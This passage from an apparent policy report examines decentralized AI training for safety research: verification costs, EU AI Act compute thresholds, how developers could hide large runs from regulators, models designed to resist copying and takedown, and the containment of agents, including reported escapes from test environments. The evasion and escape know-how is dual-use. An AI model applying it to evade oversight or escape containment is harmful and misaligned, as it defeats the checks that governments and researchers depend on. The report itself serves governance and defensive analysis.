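Confidential computing slows work fairly little when it is configured well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a slowdown of about 1% to 3% for well-configured inference and 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs. Training slows more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, which they have to encrypt. Poorly configured inference software slowed by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but an independent study found only a slightly larger slowdown for inference. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured 4% to 8% on H100s at ETH Zurich.

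If the training penalty were the same on H100s, it would add roughly $5,000 to $6,500 to the cost of the $43,000 pre-training run from the earlier examples. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead. They also used a single machine, so the overhead of encrypting traffic between distant sites is still unclear.

For most confidential safety work, a few known partners would be better than open entry, even if they work at separate sites. The researchers would know who held each copy of the data and weights, and could agree on rules in writing. CHORUS's assumption of an honest majority would also be much more believable. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience both used approved participants, so decentralized training doesn't require open entry. Each extra site still gives hackers another target, and a truly dangerous model should be kept on one isolated machine.

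### One experiment, three ways to run it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether bad advice in the training data makes a 32-billion-parameter model misbehave. The experiment has three fine-tuning runs on bad advice and three on good advice, each taking an hour on eight H100s. The six runs use 48 H100-hours, which cost $142 at the late-November price.

If several participants share the work, each should do whole runs, so that a dishonest participant can spoil only their own. In the EPFL experiment, by contrast, the averaging of adapters let one attacker affect many nodes. With three partners, each should do one run for each side of the comparison, so that a mistake at one site affects both sides.

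TOPLOC can't show that someone trained a model on the right data. The simplest check is to repeat the training run on a trusted machine and compare how the two models behave.

| | Open entry | Approved partners | One research cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Deliberate tampering, or the wrong model or data | Mistakes or a hacked account | The researcher's own mistakes |
| Sensible check | Repeat all six runs on a trusted machine | Repeat one run at another site | Repeat one run |
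| Cost of the check | $142 | $24 | $24, or free within an award |
| Who could read the data and weights | Every participant who receives them | Staff at three known sites | The researcher and the center's administrators |
| Delay before starting | Time to recruit strangers | Time to agree on rules and software | About three to five weeks for a NAIRR start-up project |

Open entry makes no sense here, because the trusted machine needed for checking could run the experiment itself. The research cloud is the best choice for a researcher who can wait, while partners with idle chips could start sooner. Strangers' machines would be more useful in a later study that needed millions of answers from a public model, since the researcher could check a random sample with a small fraction of the compute needed to generate them all.

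## What dangers does decentralized compute create for the public?

Checks on untrusted machines protect researchers from dishonest participants, but they don't protect people outside the project. Decentralized compute could harm those people mainly by letting someone train a powerful model without any government noticing, or by spreading hazardous experiments across machines that nobody has secured.

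### Why governments watch data centers

Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on large data centers being few and easy to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimates that the largest training runs need well above 100 megawatts, about as much power as 80,000 households use. Satellites can photograph a site of that size, and only a few companies can afford one. A government that knows where these sites are can ask the owners what they are training and, if the law allows, order them to stop.

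Scattered training weakens this kind of oversight. A single developer could spread a run over many small sites and keep them all secret. A community network open to strangers can't be secret, but if it has no central organizer, a government may have nobody to give orders to. Kryś and colleagues knew of no training network that completely lacked a central organizer in 2025, and companies ran both Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B.

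A developer could also rent chips from several cloud companies so that none of them saw the whole run. INTELLECT-1's machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes, so a run split this way may create little unusual traffic. Cloud companies would probably have to share customer information to detect it.

### How Covenant-72B compares with legal thresholds

Laws often use training compute as a rough sign of how dangerous a model could be. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates the cost of secretly crossing various compute thresholds. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors strict international limits on AI.

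| Training compute | Rule | Covenant-72B | Hidden sites needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guide for recognizing a general-purpose model | 4.8 times above | – | – |
| 10^24 | Proposed international ban on larger pre-training runs | About half | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 21 times below | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 | SB 53, a California law on the largest models | 210 times below | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

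The EU's AI Act sets the 10^25 threshold (European Commission, *Article 51*). Developers of models above it must assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The 10^23 figure comes from European Commission (2025) guidelines, which call it only an "indicative criterion". A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, but not if it is good at only a narrow set of tasks. Covenant-72B therefore almost certainly counts as general-purpose, but the EU doesn't presume that it poses a systemic risk.

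Most models trained for safety experiments are below both figures. Each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained to test data filtering took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission changed the lower figure it first proposed because it considered models that non-commercial groups train purely for research unrepresentative of what the law should cover. Among the pooled projects, Apertus came closest to the 10^25 threshold, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

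### How easily someone could hide a large run

Rahman's estimates assume a very strict rule, proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025, under which owners must register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. They also assume that a developer keeps every site below that limit, connects the sites at 100 megabits a second, and trains for up to two years. Small sites can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. The 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one that a single well-planned cluster could train with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

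The estimate for 10^26 is very uncertain because Rahman based the simulation on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. The estimates for 10^24 and 10^25 are more believable because they involve only 2 and 34 sites, respectively.

But a developer might not need to scatter the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that facilities equal to 10,000 or more H100s are mostly detectable if their owners don't try to hide them. If the owners do, inspectors couldn't rule out hidden facilities equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so a single hidden facility could cross it much faster than Rahman's 34 sites.

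Rahman doubts that governments could find scattered sites by monitoring internet traffic. Each site would need less than 40 megabits a second, while the average American household can upload at 57, and developers could disguise the traffic pattern. Chip registries look more promising because scattered training wastes compute and so requires more chips. Timed signals from known servers could also help to verify where chips are, since no reply can travel faster than light. Whistleblowers and inspections would help too.

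*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, which could help inspectors check what its owner is doing. The method covers only clusters that inspectors already know about, so it would have to work alongside a registry.

A registry would also affect safety researchers. Under the 16-H100 rule, a university group with four H100s wouldn't have to register, but the Center for AI Safety and each Covenant-72B peer would. Each peer's eight B200s have about the same rated speed as 18 H100s. Registration would be a small burden for a cluster with permanent staff, but it would make anonymous participation in such networks much harder.

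### Whether it matters that the networks are behind

Epoch AI expects that decentralized networks won't catch up with the largest training runs this decade. If so, governments can still oversee the most capable models by watching a few companies. But Epoch AI also points out that if enforcement depends on large data centers, decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate.

A more pessimistic view is that fixed compute thresholds will become less useful every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade, governments could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs if decentralized training keeps improving. Better training methods would also weaken the thresholds. Rahman cites an estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take 3.7 × 10^23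 in 2026, less than Covenant-72B used.

Covenant-72B is much less capable than that, though. It roughly matches Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, with a little over half the training compute. That is less than a twofold improvement in compute efficiency in almost three years. A better-run network could train a much more capable model with the same compute.

Epoch AI and the pessimists could both be right, because a model doesn't have to be among the best to be dangerous. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after companies build better models.

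The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the law's thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for systemic risk to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Raising the threshold would exempt more of what decentralized networks might train, while lowering it to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover public projects such as Apertus. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, which would be a more precise way to deal with one worrying model.

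For now, anyone who wants a capable model without a company's supervision can download one. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training would matter more if companies stopped releasing weights. They also see benefits in networks that prevent a few companies from controlling all advanced AI. They expect export controls on chips to remain useful because decentralized training still needs many chips.

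### Who is responsible when many people train a model

Under the AI Act, most duties fall on a model's provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as the organization that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Covenant AI seems to fit this definition because it chose the design and data and released the weights. The peers supplied computing power, so they probably don't count as providers.

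According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), if a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the contracts. Universities that pool their chips should therefore agree in writing who is responsible before they start training.

A network without an organizer would have no obvious provider, so it is unclear who would estimate a model's total compute and notify the Commission if it will exceed 10^25 FLOP. A provider must send this notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. The law is based on the assumption that developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore predict this. Covenant AI had to extend its training schedule when fewer peers joined than it had planned for, but it could still estimate total compute from its target number of tokens.

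Enforcement raises the same problem. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can't fine a network that has no legal owner. It could order a website to remove a model's weights, but that wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

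Researchers who fine-tune someone else's model have much less to worry about, because they become providers only if they use more than a third as much compute as the original training took. For Covenant-72B, that would be about 111,000 H100-hours, or $330,000 at the late-November price. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they go on the market. A deliberately unsafe test model would probably be exempt while its creators kept it private, but publishing its weights might end the exemption.

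### Models that no participant can copy

Pluralis wants to build networks in which no participant can assemble the whole model. Even if the model is split into stages, someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had copied every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent stages copied at different times from working together.

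In a simplified case, one stage ends with a matrix V and the next begins with a matrix U. The machine with V picks a random matrix T and sends it to the machine with U. The two machines then change their weights as follows:

V′ = V × T

U′ = T⁻¹ × U

T⁻¹ reverses T, so the model gives the same answers. Both machines delete T and later repeat the process with a new random matrix.

The idea also works with single numbers. If V is 6 and U is 5, their product is 30. If T is 2, V becomes 12 and U becomes 2.5, and the product is still 30. But a thief who copied V before the change and U after it would get 6 × 2.5, or 15. The thief could easily guess T if it were a single number, but in a model as wide as Pluralis-8B, T would be a matrix of 26 million numbers.

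Long and colleagues simulated the method on small models using single machines. After 10,000 changes to their weights, models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters performed almost exactly as before. Changing the weights every 30 seconds slowed their answers by about 3%. The researchers also tried to repair a model assembled from copies taken at different times, and this took at least 60% as much compute as training a new one.

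The purpose of preventing participants from copying the finished model is mainly economic. If they could copy it, they could use or sell it without paying the network, and Long and colleagues argue that few people would then contribute to a very expensive training run.

This would make safety research harder because outsiders could ask the model questions but couldn't study its checkpoints or fine-tune away its refusals. A participant with one stage could see some activations, but a deception probe trained on them would soon stop working because the random matrices keep changing how the model represents information between layers. Long and colleagues acknowledge these problems and warn that someone could use their method to run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use.

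It is also unclear who could withdraw the model. A company can stop serving its model, but this one would keep running as long as enough participants supported it. In principle, authorities could break it by shutting down every machine that held a particular stage, because older copies of that stage wouldn't work with the rest of the model. But the network doesn't reveal which machine holds which stage, and the machines could be in many countries.

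The design would, however, prevent a criminal from stealing the model and removing its safeguards. That could make the design safer than publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, provided someone had tested the model and could enforce the safeguards.

The protection would be weaker in a small network. In a network with seven stages, such as Agora, someone who secretly ran seven machines would have about a 0.6% chance of getting one machine assigned to each stage, and could keep rejoining until that happened. More stages would make this much harder.

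As a possible compromise, a named organizer could keep a complete copy of the model at a secure site where independent assessors can inspect it. Participants would have to trust the organizer, but those in the Pluralis-8B run already had to trust Pluralis.

### When the experiment itself is dangerous

Some safety experiments create the dangers that researchers want to prevent. Researchers may train a model to deceive, remove its safeguards to find out what it knows about weapons, or let an agent attack a computer system. In July 2026, agents reached outside systems during tests by a leading company and by a government institute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief has cited agents escaping their environments when calling for international rules.

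Small groups may soon have to contain similar agents. If open-weight models are three to six months behind, as DeepSeek estimated, they may already be about as capable as July's public models.

A small group can isolate one server fairly well. It can copy the software and websites an agent needs onto the server and then disconnect the server from the internet. The agent should have no real passwords, and its commands should run in a virtual machine that researchers can delete. These precautions make the test less realistic, so the model is more likely to recognize it as a test. A rented server is harder to isolate because researchers need a connection to reach it and rely partly on the cloud company's security.

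A volunteer network can't disconnect its machines from the internet, because they need it to receive work. Using many machines also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If 100 volunteers each had a 1% chance of setting up their machine badly, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would. With three approved partners, the chance would be about 3%.

An organizer could reduce this danger by using volunteers' machines only to generate text and running the agent's commands at one isolated site. But the volunteers could still read any attack instructions the model wrote, so networks of strangers are a poor choice for experiments with dangerous agents.

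### Which risks safety research adds

Many of these risks would exist even without safety research. DiLoCo, SparseLoCo and Agora's code are already public, and people can already download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. A safety group that uses existing software to train an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model gives criminals almost nothing new.

Safety research adds risk when it produces something dangerous that isn't already available, such as a reliable new way to bypass safeguards or a model with unusual knowledge of weapons. The risk also depends on the model's abilities. A trillion-parameter agent trained to deceive needs much stricter precautions than a small model trained to give reckless medical advice, which can do little harm in a laboratory.

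Paying engineers to improve decentralized training would also add some risk, because the improvements could help people hide large training runs. Safety groups can avoid adding this risk by renting a cluster or using a research cloud.

| Risk | Does safety research add to it? | Most useful safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone secretly trains a large model | Only if it improves the methods | Chip registries, inspections and whistleblowing | Small sites are hard to find |
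| A participant copies an unsafe model or dangerous data | Yes | Closed membership | Hackers could break into a member's machine |
| Someone misuses a published model or method | Yes, if it goes beyond what is already public | Staged release | Nobody can recall what has already been released |
| An agent reaches outside systems | Yes | A secure public site | Isolation makes tests less realistic |
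| Nobody can inspect or withdraw a model | Only if researchers choose such a design | A named organizer with a complete copy at a secure site | Everyone has to trust the organizer |

Closed membership limits who can see an unsafe model, but it doesn't stop an agent from escaping a member's machine. In a staged release, researchers could publish their findings first and share the weights only with groups that agree to security rules. They could release the weights publicly later if tests showed the model added little to what people could already download.

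Secure public sites would most help small groups that can't afford their own security staff. A research cloud could set aside one isolated server, publish a list of the experiments it allows, and have staff ready to stop a job. The list would give researchers the clear rules that NAIRR and Britain's research cloud don't yet provide.
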